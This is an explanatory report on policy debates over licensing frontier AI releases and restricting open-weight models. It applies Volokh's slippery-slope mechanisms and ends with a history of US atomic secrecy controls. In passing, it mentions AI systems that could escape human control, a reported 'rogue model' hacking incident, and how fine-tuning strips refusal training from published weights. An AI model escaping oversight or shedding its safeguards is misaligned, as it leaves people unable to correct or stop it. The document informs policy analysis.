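# Slippery-slope risks of licensing frontier AI releases and restricting open-weight models

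## What licensing and open-weight restrictions are, and why some fear where they lead

Licensing rules forbid a company to release a highly capable AI model until the government permits it. Restrictions on open-weight models forbid publishing a trained model for anyone to download and run. Governments have long required permission before a company sells a medicine or starts up a nuclear plant, and supporters want similar treatment for AI models that could help someone build a weapon or that could escape human control. Many critics take those dangers seriously too, but they fear that an office with the power to approve a handful of models will eventually decide what programmers may build, what researchers may publish and where they may work.

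### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, applies the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Older models therefore drop out of the category automatically as the most advanced models improve. The article puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

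Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. The policy analyst Gregory Smith explains in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) that these numbers start out random, and training on massive amounts of data adjusts them until the program can write software or pass the bar exam. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Copying the finished weights costs very little by comparison, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it.

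The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models on computers they control. Users reach the models through an app or a software interface (API) and receive only the answers. The company can therefore monitor requests, refuse them, correct a fault for every user at once, close an account or take the model offline. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models became unavailable to the public in June 2026, after the Commerce Department applied export controls to them.

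A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these controls. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Most models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose.

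A company has several options between keeping a model secret and making it fully public. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. Some publish the weights but withhold the training code and data, which is why the *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source". Meta's Llama models, for example, can be downloaded, but they carry licence conditions and come without the training code.

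Open weights let a small company or a university build on work it could never afford to do itself, adapt a model to a minority language, or analyse medical records without sending them to someone else's server. They also let more outsiders look for flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. It also points out that thieves could release weights a developer has kept private. It reports no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but says it is doubtful that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A rule against publishing weights is therefore of limited use if the weights are poorly guarded.

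### Eight instruments, from disclosure to a ban

Governments can do a good deal short of licensing. The instruments below run roughly from the mildest to the strictest.

| Instrument | Who must act first | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes facts about the model and its risks | The release goes ahead |
| Incident reports | The developer reports after something goes wrong | The model stays in use |
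| Audit | The developer brings in an outside examiner | The release goes ahead, unless the law makes a passed audit a condition |
| Registration | The developer puts itself or its models on an official list | Work continues |
| Advance notice | The developer tells the government, then waits a fixed time | The release goes ahead when the time runs out |
| Release licence | The developer applies for permission | The release stays unlawful |
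| Emergency halt | The government orders a stop | The model stays in use |
| Ban | Nobody, since there is nothing to apply for | The act stays unlawful until lawmakers change the rule |

Under disclosure and incident-reporting rules, a company that complies can release a model without anyone's approval. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted such rules, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The proposed FRONTIER Act would add federal requirements. According to a July summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they deploy it, and report critical safety incidents to a federal under secretary. The penalty would be up to $1 million per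 violation per day.

In September, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they have until 31 December to hire the auditors. The FRONTIER Act would have the government license auditing organisations, but its July version let developers release models without a licence. A count of "licensing bills" could therefore include bills that don't require a licence to release a model.

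President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came close to registration. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report when they were developing, or intended to develop, certain powerful models, along with their security measures and test results. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. His order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary system closer to advance notice, under which a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

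The AI Kill Switch Act is the nearest example of an emergency halt. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The largest developers would also have to keep the technical means to shut their systems down, according to the sponsors' summary from Rep. Lieu's office. Without those means, an order to stop might achieve little. Some politicians want an outright ban. Senator Bernie Sanders would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

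### Why a licence differs in kind

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March. Under a 30-day notice rule, it tells the government that day and releases the model on 31 March, unless an official finds a reason to object and has the legal power to act on it. Under a licensing rule, the company applies on 1 March and may still be waiting on 31 March, perhaps because the agency is short of staff or nobody there wants to sign. Although no official has refused the application, the company can't release the model while it waits, just as if it had been refused.

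Under a licensing rule, a developer cannot release a model if the agency does not respond to its application. The rule moves the burden of persuasion from the government to the applicant, and it lets the agency stop a release without stating a reason that a court could review. A statute can soften this effect by treating silence after a fixed number of days as consent, but the rule is then close to an advance notice requirement.

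An emergency halt can hurt a company more than a slow licence, since it may pull a product that millions of people use. But unlike a licensing requirement, a halt power leaves the model available until an identifiable government official acts to restrict it. Someone can therefore consistently support a halt power and oppose licensing. The Center for American Progress takes a similar position. It objects to secret executive approvals and wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

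The effect of a licence also depends on which activity it covers. Smith distinguishes three stages at which a government could require one: assembling the computers, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers. The conditions could include protection against theft, tests for dangerous capabilities and monitoring after release. A training licence reaches much further than a release licence because it restricts work on models that may never be released. Smith wants requirements at all three stages, arguing that a rival state could steal a model from an insecure data centre before any deployment rule applied to it.

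### The case for licensing

The argument for requiring permission before release starts with the size of the possible harm. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incidents it lists include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Fines and lawsuits work well enough against ordinary corporate wrongs because both the company and the victims are still around for compensation to be paid. That might not be true after a catastrophe. A company can also owe far more than it owns, and raising the penalty past what it owns does not deter it further.

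The *International AI Safety Report* records that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Competition pushes companies to put speed before caution, and they have commercial reasons to keep what they know to themselves. A government that waits for proof of harm therefore depends on evidence held mostly by those companies.

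The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, in which a system operates outside anyone's command with no clear way to regain it. Concern grew over the summer. The Kill Switch bill followed a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and what one headline called a "rogue model". According to Rep. Whitesides's office, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The statement did not ask for licences, but it shows that people inside the industry are also concerned. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) compares AI with social media, where the senator thinks Congress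 failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

The case for restrictions is strongest for published weights, because nobody can correct a mistake after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" once a model is released, and prioritises testing that includes deliberately retraining a model for harm before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours a tiered approach, with open release where it is safe and deferral where it is not. Defenders of openness often ask about marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger from existing models and tools. This is a fair question, but many small additions can add up to a large one, and people who assess each release separately will miss it.

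Licensing and open-weight restrictions both depend on pre-deployment tests that do not yet reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Smith, who favours licensing, calls the science of evaluation "very much in its infancy". A licensing office would therefore approve some dangerous models and hold back some harmless ones. Supporters can answer that wrongful approval is the worse error, because the office can reverse a refusal next month but cannot undo a publication. That argument is persuasive for open weights but weaker for a model on a company's own servers, where monitoring and the power to halt the model could provide much of the same protection, though not all of it, since some damage happens before anyone can intervene. Smith also warns that overbroad rules could entrench a few powerful companies or needlessly halt progress.

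### The worry about where it leads

The slippery-slope claim is that adopting a narrow rule now makes a broader and worse rule more likely later. The broader rule could control models, publications or people. A licence for the few most capable models might come to cover ordinary ones, or officials might attach conditions unrelated to safety, such as what a model may tell users about politics. Restrictions on publishing downloadable weights might extend to code and scientific papers that explain how to build a model. A government that treats knowledge of AI as dangerous may also want a say in which foreigners work in a laboratory, or in whether its own researchers may take jobs abroad. A critic may find one of these extensions likely and another far-fetched, and evidence about one does not settle the others.

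Restrictions on publications raise the problem of prior restraint, in which the government blocks material before it is published. The public never sees the material, so it has little means of judging whether the officials were right. In a libel case, by contrast, people can read the story before a court decides whether the newspaper must pay damages. A licence for a hosted model resembles approval of a product. A licence to post weights is also permission to publish, so the open-weight question attracts free-speech objections that a rule about company servers may escape.

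*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the main American export regulations can already require a licence to send listed software abroad. They also count showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the country as an export, and forbid Americans to support certain weapons and chip projects without permission. They generally don't cover software that its makers have published without restriction. Critics can cite these rules as proof that controlling goods is close to controlling people, while supporters can cite the exemption for published software as proof that the law can limit such controls.

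### The position in December 2026

No federal statute requires a licence to release an AI model. The June order disclaims any authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* interprets it as stopping short of both licensing and preclearance. In practice, companies have waited for informal approval since the export order of 12 June. Five senators called the standards for that approval opaque in a letter announced in August (Sen. Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Three main proposals before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, though one is still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes only Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full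 licensing regime, and says it would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

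## How a narrow rule can lead to a broader one

Someone who opposes a licensing bill because of what it might become is predicting what legislators, officials, judges and voters will later decide. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), calls the first decision A and the feared later one B. A might be a licence for the most capable models that companies run on their own servers, and B a licence for publishing weights as well. Volokh does not require A to resemble B or logically entail it.

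### Fallacy or forecast

People who make slippery-slope arguments commit a fallacy when they call a distinction worthless because nobody can draw it exactly. No exact amount of training computation separates a frontier model from an ordinary one, but legislators can still set a threshold, as they do with speed limits. It is also a fallacy to call a broader rule inevitable after showing only that it is possible.

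A slippery-slope argument about what people will probably do is a forecast, which may be good or bad. Volokh asks whether later citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line between A and B, not just whether they could. Frederick Schauer had the same concern in *Slippery Slopes* (1985), which Volokh calls the leading law review article on the subject. Schauer wrote that the fear arises because a principle may have to be applied by someone other than whoever wrote it. He thought a slope claim depends on imprecise language or on people's limited grasp of a distinction. Volokh partly disagrees, because later decision-makers may understand the line well and move it on purpose.

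Schauer also distinguishes slippery slopes from rules whose justification is too broad from the start. A bill requiring a licence for any model that "could contribute to serious harm" would already cover open-weight models, without any later expansion. This objection concerns the bill's wording, and better wording can answer it.

In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), the economists Rizzo and Whitman identify three parts in every slippery-slope argument: an acceptable first decision, a later "danger case" that is clearly unacceptable, and a process by which accepting the first decision makes the danger case more likely. Without that process, the argument gives no reason to expect the first decision to lead to the danger case. They also describe three objections that a believer in rational choice would raise.

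One objection to slippery-slope arguments is that they treat future decision-makers as if they had no choice, when they could refuse the broader rule (B) if it is bad. Volokh replies that "we" are different people at different times, and that a majority can still have the power to stop B but no longer want to. Another objection is that if B is so bad and so predictable, the narrow rule (A) should already look bad. That is correct, and a careful slippery-slope argument counts A's share of the expected harm from B against A.

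The remaining objection, which Rizzo and Whitman call presentism, is harder to answer. Perhaps B will look right to people in ten years because they will know more. A future Congress might license open-weight models because it has learned that they are dangerous. A critic who counts every extension as a mistake assumes that today's information is the best anyone will have. Volokh thinks this possibility should reassure us only if we doubt our own view that B is bad and expect that whatever persuades others will persuade us too. It therefore matters a lot whether opinion changes for a good reason, such as new test results, or merely because people are used to licensing.

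*Living on a Slippery Slope*, an essay on causal slope arguments, warns that people fall for them easily, even when the details are vague or absent, and that another argument can usually make the same point better. A critic of licensing might therefore do better to say "this clause lets the agency redefine a covered model without a vote" than "this is the thin end of the wedge", because the first claim is easier to check. Volokh also thinks the bare warning deserves its bad reputation, and instead lists mechanisms by which a narrow rule can lead to a broader one.

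### Costs and loopholes

Volokh's running example is gun registration, which opponents fear will lead to confiscation. Of the six routes he lists, he finds only two fairly plausible. In both, registration makes confiscation easier, and nobody's opinion of guns has to change. Police with a register need to visit only the registered owners who fail to hand in their guns, instead of searching every home, and the register may give a judge grounds to issue the search warrants. Governments in England, New York City and Australia did confiscate some weapons after requiring registration, though Volokh says it is impossible to be sure that registration helped cause it.

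Sunk costs can also change a vote. In Volokh's imaginary town, 60% of people like street cameras with face recognition and permanent archives, 20% would accept cameras only without those features, and 20% want no cameras at all. But 30% of the people who like some version oppose it because of the price. The full system would therefore get 42% of the vote if proposed at the outset, while plain cameras would get 56%. Once the town has paid for plain cameras, price is no longer an objection, and the full system gets 60%.

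Suppose Congress sets up an office to license a dozen closed models a year. The office hires examiners, buys secure computers for testing and builds a reporting system that shows which company is training what. When a senator later proposes to extend licensing to the next fifty models, nobody can object that the government lacks the staff or the data. If the first licences go smoothly, people who liked the idea but doubted the government's competence may also support the extension, though they may oppose it if the office is run badly. The mechanism is weaker for open weights, because an office built to examine a few large American companies would know little about an anonymous uploader or a laboratory abroad, and would still have to pay most of the cost of stopping them.

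Loopholes in a narrow rule also create pressure for a broader one. After Volokh wrote a newspaper article in favour of cameras that photograph drivers running red lights, readers pointed out that a driver could defeat the camera with a floppy hat and sunglasses. They added that the state would then be tempted to fine the car's owner regardless of who was driving. People who would have called that unfair at the outset might accept it after watching others evade the cameras. Volokh calls this an enforcement need slope. Some people mildly dislike a law but dislike seeing it flouted even more, so they oppose it before it passes and support harsher enforcement afterwards.

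A licence that covered only closed models would be easy to avoid. A company facing a long wait for approval could publish the weights instead, which needs no permission, and a hosting firm could offer the same model to the public the next morning. Even lawmakers who never wanted licensing might decide that a rule so easy to escape is worse than either no rule or a complete one. Of all the mechanisms, this one seems the most likely to extend a closed-only licence to open weights, because the exemption covers the releases that nobody can take back.

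### A vote that slides

A legislature can end up with a policy most of its members don't want when enough voters rank the compromise last. Suppose there are three options: 0 requires no licence, A requires one for closed models only, and B requires one for open-weight models too. Opinion in an invented electorate divides as follows.

| Share of voters | Ranking, best to worst | Their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
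| 30% | 0, B, A | Licensing is a mistake, but exempting the models nobody can recall is a worse one |
| 40% | B, A, 0 | The more models the licence covers, the better |
| 30% | A, 0, B | License the big closed models, but leave open publication alone |

Licensing only closed models (A) beats no licensing (0) by 70 to 30. Licensing all models (B) then beats A, also by 70 to 30, because the people who never wanted a licence prefer a complete one to a partial one. Yet 60% of voters prefer 0 to B, so B would have lost if it had been proposed at the start. The voters who wanted to license only closed models got their first choice for a while, but their votes for A made their worst outcome possible.

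B may not last, because the same 60% could vote to return to 0, and the cycle could then begin again. Volokh's examples avoid such cycles by assuming that any change in the law needs a mild supermajority of 55%, but here 60% favour repeal. B would survive if repeal needed more than 60%. In the United States, for example, a president who favours B can veto the repeal, and Congress needs two thirds of each house to override the veto. B may also survive if some opponents of licensing stop minding it once the government has built the office, just as Volokh's thrifty voters stopped minding the cameras.

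The slide would not happen if the opponents of licensing ranked A second and B last, because A would then beat B by 60 to 40 and remain in place. The danger in this example comes entirely from people who rank the closed-only licence last of the three options. A pollster could estimate how many there are, but most polls cover one proposal at a time and would miss them.

Voters who want only the closed-model licence (A) could guard against the broader rule (B) by voting for no rule (0) in the first round. A would then lose by 60 to 40, even though 70% of voters prefer it to no rule. Volokh calls this loss the slippery slope inefficiency, and suggests that a constitutional right can reduce it, because moderates can vote for A with less fear if courts would strike down B.

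The gun owners in Volokh's example later gained such a right. *Slippery Slope June*, published on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that the Supreme Court held gun confiscation unconstitutional in *D.C. v. Heller* (2008), but that the decision was five to four and a later court might overrule it. Someone who relies on free-speech law to stop model licensing from extending to published weights similarly depends on how future judges rule.

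### What people get used to

People also often change their minds about what is right, and the law itself can be the reason. Volokh describes an "is-ought heuristic," in which busy people treat a law's existence as some evidence that the reasons behind it are sound. Someone who knows nothing about peyote may sensibly infer from the ban that it is dangerous. Volokh cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when respondents heard that Congress had enacted them. This shows that the effect can be large, at least in survey answers, but not how long it lasts or whether it carries over to a further law.

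In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a person dials. After the September 11 attacks, Congress considered similar tracking of email addresses and web visits. Volokh observes that most people on both sides of the debate assumed the telephone ruling was correct and argued only about whether the internet was like a telephone.

In a hypothetical AI version, Congress licenses closed models in 2027. A legislator who arrives in 2037 has never seen a frontier model released without approval, so an unapproved release of any kind looks as irregular as an unapproved medicine. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* explains that a law shifts attitudes through its justification as the public perceives it, so how far this goes depends on what people think the licence is for. If they believe it exists because certain models failed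 tests for help with biological weapons, they may want it for open-weight models that fail the same tests but see no reason to extend it to a homework tutor. They may want it for the tutor too if they believe it exists because AI is dangerous.

Volokh expects attitudes to shift most where people have no firm views, where the subject looks complicated and where they trust the institution that made the rule. Model licensing is complicated, but a licensing law would do very little to change people's views of right and wrong if they saw it as a favour to a few large companies.

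Small changes to a rule can pass without persuading anyone. Voters have limited time, reporters don't want to cover every amendment in a series, and legislators don't want to look fanatical by fighting over a detail. Volokh illustrates this with the frog in slowly heating water, while noting that real frogs reportedly don't behave that way. Suppose a licence applies above some compute threshold, and the agency may halve that threshold by regulation. After five halvings, even if none made the news, the licence would apply at about 3% of the original threshold.

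Lowering a law's compute threshold is not necessarily an abuse. If better methods let developers reach the same dangerous capability with a thirtieth of the computation, a fixed threshold would miss models that the original law was meant to catch. A critic would have to show that the rule now covers weaker models, and the lower threshold alone isn't enough to show that. Small steps can also provoke more resistance than one large step would. Volokh gives the example of voters who object equally to every tax rise, whatever its size. A government that wants to raise a tax from 20% to 40% may then find one big fight easier than ten small ones.

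### Who gains strength

A law can also change the electorate that votes on the next one. In another of Volokh's invented examples, half the voters own guns. Owners oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20% and everyone else supports it by 75% to 25%, so the ban loses, 52.5% to 47.5%. The legislature then makes guns harder to buy, and over the years the share of owners falls to 40%. The ban now wins, 53% to 47%, although neither group has changed its views.

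If a licence cost each applicant several million dollars a year in lawyers and testing, small developers would drop out. The remaining companies, having already paid for compliance, would be glad to see free, downloadable competitors face the same expense. The agency's staff, and the consultants and test laboratories that earn money from the licence, would also have reasons to favour a wider one. They could sincerely believe it was needed, since, as Volokh remarks of prison guards and military contractors, people like to believe that their work is useful.

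Some of these interests may oppose a broader rule, however. Licensed companies may lobby hard against new conditions on themselves. Universities and small firms that depend on open weights might ignore a licence for closed models, but if they organised against it, the licence would make a later restriction on open weights harder to pass. Volokh acknowledges that gun registration could similarly energise gun owners and make them better at fighting further controls.

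A political movement that wins one vote can gain momentum for the next because it looks stronger. Legislators can't directly observe how many votes a lobby controls, so they infer it from who won last time. Lobbyists fight over this momentum, but one win doesn't guarantee the next. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in May 1991, Charles Schumer, then a congressman, declared the gun lobby's stranglehold broken. That October, the House voted 247 to 177 against adding a ban on thirteen types of assault weapon to a crime bill.

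If Congress passed a modest licence over the AI industry's united opposition, members who had feared the industry's money might then support a broader bill they would have avoided before. If the companies had endorsed the licence from the start, members would learn much less about the industry's power from its passage. Because voters can't easily judge any of this, Volokh defends a rule of thumb that many people find distasteful, which is to be suspicious of a modest proposal when its backers openly want the drastic one. The rule saves time and is sometimes right. But it would also lead a critic to reject a good licence because of who else supports it, and Volokh admits that it can coarsen debate.

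### Extension by analogy in court

Judges apply the reasoning in earlier opinions to new facts. Suppose a court upholds a licence requirement for publishing weights, reasoning that weights operate a machine and convey no ideas to a reader. In the next case, the government wants to require a licence for training code, which also operates a machine. In a third case, it objects to a scientific paper containing a detailed recipe that another program could turn into code. Courts could extend the rule to the paper without misreading the earlier opinion.

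The first court could try to prevent this by ruling on a narrower ground, for instance that weights alone let anyone run a finished model. Schauer points out that a narrower ground is always available, but that this doesn't defeat the slippery-slope objection. Future judges may find the distinction arbitrary. They feel a duty to treat like cases alike, and they are only weakly bound by a court's statement that its ruling should not be extended.

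Analogies can equally well expand freedom. American courts first gave strong protection to political advocacy. In *Winters v. New York* (1948), the Supreme Court extended protection to entertainment, partly because it found the line between informing and entertaining too hard to draw. It later protected much sexual material as well. Volokh suspects that some of the judges who took the first step would have been surprised by the last. Supporters of licensing could fear a similar slope. If a court protected the publication of weights, later courts might find it hard to explain why the government may license a hosted model at all.

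### When the narrow rule is still worth adopting

Nearly every law could lead to something worse, so the existence of a mechanism can't settle the matter. Volokh breaks the decision down into how much you like A, how much you dislike B, and how likely A is to lead others to support B. In arithmetic, adopt A if

net benefit of A > (chance of B with A − chance of B without A) × loss from B.

Suppose the licence would do 10 units of good, after subtracting the burden on developers from the harm it prevents, and the broad rule would do 100 units of harm. The broad rule has a 5% chance of being adopted without the licence and a 12% chance with it. The licence therefore raises the chance by 7 percentage points, which adds 7 units of expected harm. It still passes the test, with a net benefit of 3 units. It would break even if it raised the chance to 15%.

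Only 7 of the 12 percentage points should be attributed to A, because the other 5 would exist without it. Critics sometimes count all 12, which gives an expected loss of 12, enough to reject the proposal. Supporters make the opposite mistake when they dismiss the risk because 12% is unlikely. A small probability of a large loss can outweigh a modest benefit. If the loss from B were 300, the same 7 points would produce an expected loss of 21.

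People disagree about the size of that loss. Someone who thinks open-weight releases will soon be dangerous may see B as a gain, and so support A partly because it could lead to B. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total gun ban, defended a ban on assault weapons for this reason. He called it purely symbolic and hoped it would prepare the public for confiscation. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still vote differently on A.

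### If refusing the narrow rule makes a harsh one likelier

The 5% in that calculation assumes that little will change if Congress rejects the licence, which supporters of licensing have good reason to question. If an unlicensed model helps someone kill thousands of people, legislators will act within weeks, and they may choose something far broader than anyone is proposing now. Volokh acknowledges in two footnotes that blocking A can make B more likely if it enrages a public that thinks somebody must do something.

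Suppose the broad rule has a 15% chance of being adopted without the licence and a 12% chance with it. The licence then reduces the risk by 3 percentage points, which adds 3 to its value and raises the total from 10 to 13. The critic and the supporter both estimate a 12% chance of the broad rule if the licence passes, but if it fails, the critic estimates 5% and the supporter 15%.

That disagreement can be taken apart further. The figures below are invented, but they add up to the totals above.

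| | Chance of a disaster | Chance of B after a disaster | Chance of B without one | Overall chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 20% | 55% | 5% | 15% |
| Licence that halves the risk | 10% | 30% | 10% | 12% |
| Licence that prevents nothing | 20% | 55% | 10% | 19% |

In quiet times, the slippery slope doubles the chance of B from 5% to 10% in both licensing cases. An effective licence offsets this increase because there are fewer disasters, and because legislators who already have a working office may be content to strengthen it. An ineffective licence doesn't reduce the number of disasters, and the public, having watched the mild rule fail, is as ready for the harsh one as it would have been without the licence, so the overall chance of B rises by 4 percentage points. The reply from crisis legislation therefore depends heavily on whether the licence works, and the tests the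 licence would rely on are still unreliable.

Frightened legislators can also use an existing rule as a template, as they did with the telephone ruling in 2001. Volokh notes that Congress didn't give the administration everything it asked for, but the earlier ruling made part of the request look ordinary. Rules made in an emergency can also outlast it. Temporary wartime rent control, for example, created a bloc of tenants who wanted to keep it. A broader rule adopted in a panic is more harmful if it lasts, which strengthens the case for any licence that would really prevent the panic. It equally strengthens the case against a licence that would only give panicked legislators an existing office to enforce the broader rule.

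### Why the probabilities are hard to estimate

Volokh wanted to illustrate the mechanisms with case studies but largely gave up, because it is hard to tell whether a broader rule would have been adopted without the narrower one before it. In 1993 an official of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, said there was no slippery slope from its rules on cigarette machines to a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000 the same commission banned smoking in all places of public accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. But other places were adopting smoking bans too, and Princeton might have done so even without the earlier rules. Similarly, the top American income tax rate rose from 2% in the 1890s to 91% in the 1950s, but the two world wars in between may have contributed to the increase.

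The record is also missing some of the cases that matter most. Rizzo and Whitman distinguish a slope argument from a slope event, and point out that a persuasive argument can prevent the event. If a warning about licensing leads Congress to reject A, nobody will know whether B would have followed. If Congress passes A with safeguards because of the warning and B never comes, the warning will seem wrong even though it may have worked. Slides that did happen make good stories, so campaigners remember them.

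Some evidence would still help. Researchers could compare governments that narrowly passed a limited rule with governments that narrowly rejected one, and see which later adopted the broad version. To test the crisis argument, they could compare what each government did after a disaster. A poll could ask people for their full ranking of 0, A and B, and an experiment could tell half of them that A is already law. Once an agency exists, researchers could check its records to see whether its staff, budget and the number of models it covers are growing faster than the danger. Volokh also recommends studying slopes that looked slippery but on which nobody slid. This would help correct histories made up of cases that went badly, including the history of controls on atomic secrets and encryption.

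Even good data would leave a wide margin of error. If twenty governments adopted a narrow licence and each had a 12% chance of later adopting the broad one, we would expect two or three to do so, compared with one if the chance were 5%. Luck alone could easily produce that difference, so forecasts can't reliably distinguish a 12% chance from a 5% one. It is more realistic to work backwards from the break-even point and ask whether a given licence, with its particular exemptions and supporters, could plausibly raise the chance of the broad rule by as much as ten points.

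## Controls on secrets, code and scientists, 1946 to 2000

Between 1946 and 2000 the US government tried to keep several kinds of knowledge from its rivals, including nuclear physics, military inventions, the expertise of individual scientists and the mathematics of encryption. We can compare these controls by what each covered at first, whether it widened, what stopped or reversed it, and how long that took.

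### Atomic secrets

In February 1939, with no law requiring secrecy, Leo Szilard, a physicist at Columbia University, started urging colleagues to hold back papers on uranium fission. By June 1940 a committee of scientists was screening such papers before publication. *Security Classification of Information*, Quist's history of American secrecy rules, describes one withheld measurement, which showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and relied instead on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Their programme might have gone quite differently had they seen the American result, which makes this one of the best historical examples of secrecy working.

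After the war, Congress had to decide what to keep secret in peacetime. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information". Legislators were struggling to separate the two when news of Soviet spying broke. The final Act restricted nearly all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing their fuel or generating nuclear power.

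The Act put this information in a category called Restricted Data. A discovery belonged to the category from the moment someone made it, without any decision by an official, so people called such information "born classified". The rule applied to private citizens too, so a physicist working at home with her own money could commit a crime by telling a colleague what she had discovered.

The Act was this broad from the start, so it is a poor example of a narrow statute that grew. Any slide was from wartime controls to peacetime ones. Quist thinks that working under wartime secrecy made peacetime controls seem less strange to scientists. That fits the idea that people get used to a rule, but it is his judgement, and he has no comparison group to test it on.

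For decades nobody challenged the Act in court, because people complied. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their private research on uranium centrifuges, and they did.

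Congress loosened the controls in 1954, eight years after imposing them, because American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries. The 1946 Act had let the commission release information only if doing so would not "adversely affect" national security. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 changed the test to "undue risk", which let officials weigh the benefits of publication, and from 1955 the commission gave companies access to some secret material. But the born-classified rule stayed, and in 1980 and 1981 Congress extended the Act to some unclassified information, such as the details of how nuclear plants guard against sabotage.

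An early version of Congress's 1980 extension would have covered information whose release "could have" a significant adverse effect. A conference committee worried that this would let officials withhold almost anything, so it changed the words to "could reasonably be expected to have".

### The Progressive

The government first went to court over Restricted Data in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The author, freelance writer Howard Morland, said his information was already public. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred publication of the technical parts.

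Judge Robert Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously harm press freedom, though later judges could repair that harm, while wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". People who want to restrict open-weight models use much the same argument today.

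The magazine soon asked Warren to reconsider, because two government reports had been found to have sat for several years on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. One of them contained all three of the bomb's key concepts. Officials had declassified the reports by mistake and removed them once they noticed. In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin refused to lift the ban. Warren held that such a mistake did not put the secret in the public domain, and he could not tell whether any foreign agent had read the reports.

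On Sunday 16 September another Wisconsin newspaper, the Madison *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing essentially the same information. The government gave up the next day. UPI's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979) reported that the government would seek dismissal of its cases against *The Progressive* and a second publication, the *Daily Californian*, but might still bring criminal charges, which it never did. An appeals court lifted the injunction on 28 September. *The Progressive* later recalled that its proofs had been locked in a bank vault for more than six months.

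The case therefore ended before any higher court ruled on whether the born-classified rule is constitutional. The government had won before the judge but still lost, because it could not restrain everyone who knew the secret. It has never sued anyone else for refusing to keep Restricted Data secret, but it hasn't given up the power. Under rules issued in 1998, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify privately generated information, and must do so personally and in writing. The Secretary first did this in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

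### Inventions that nobody may describe

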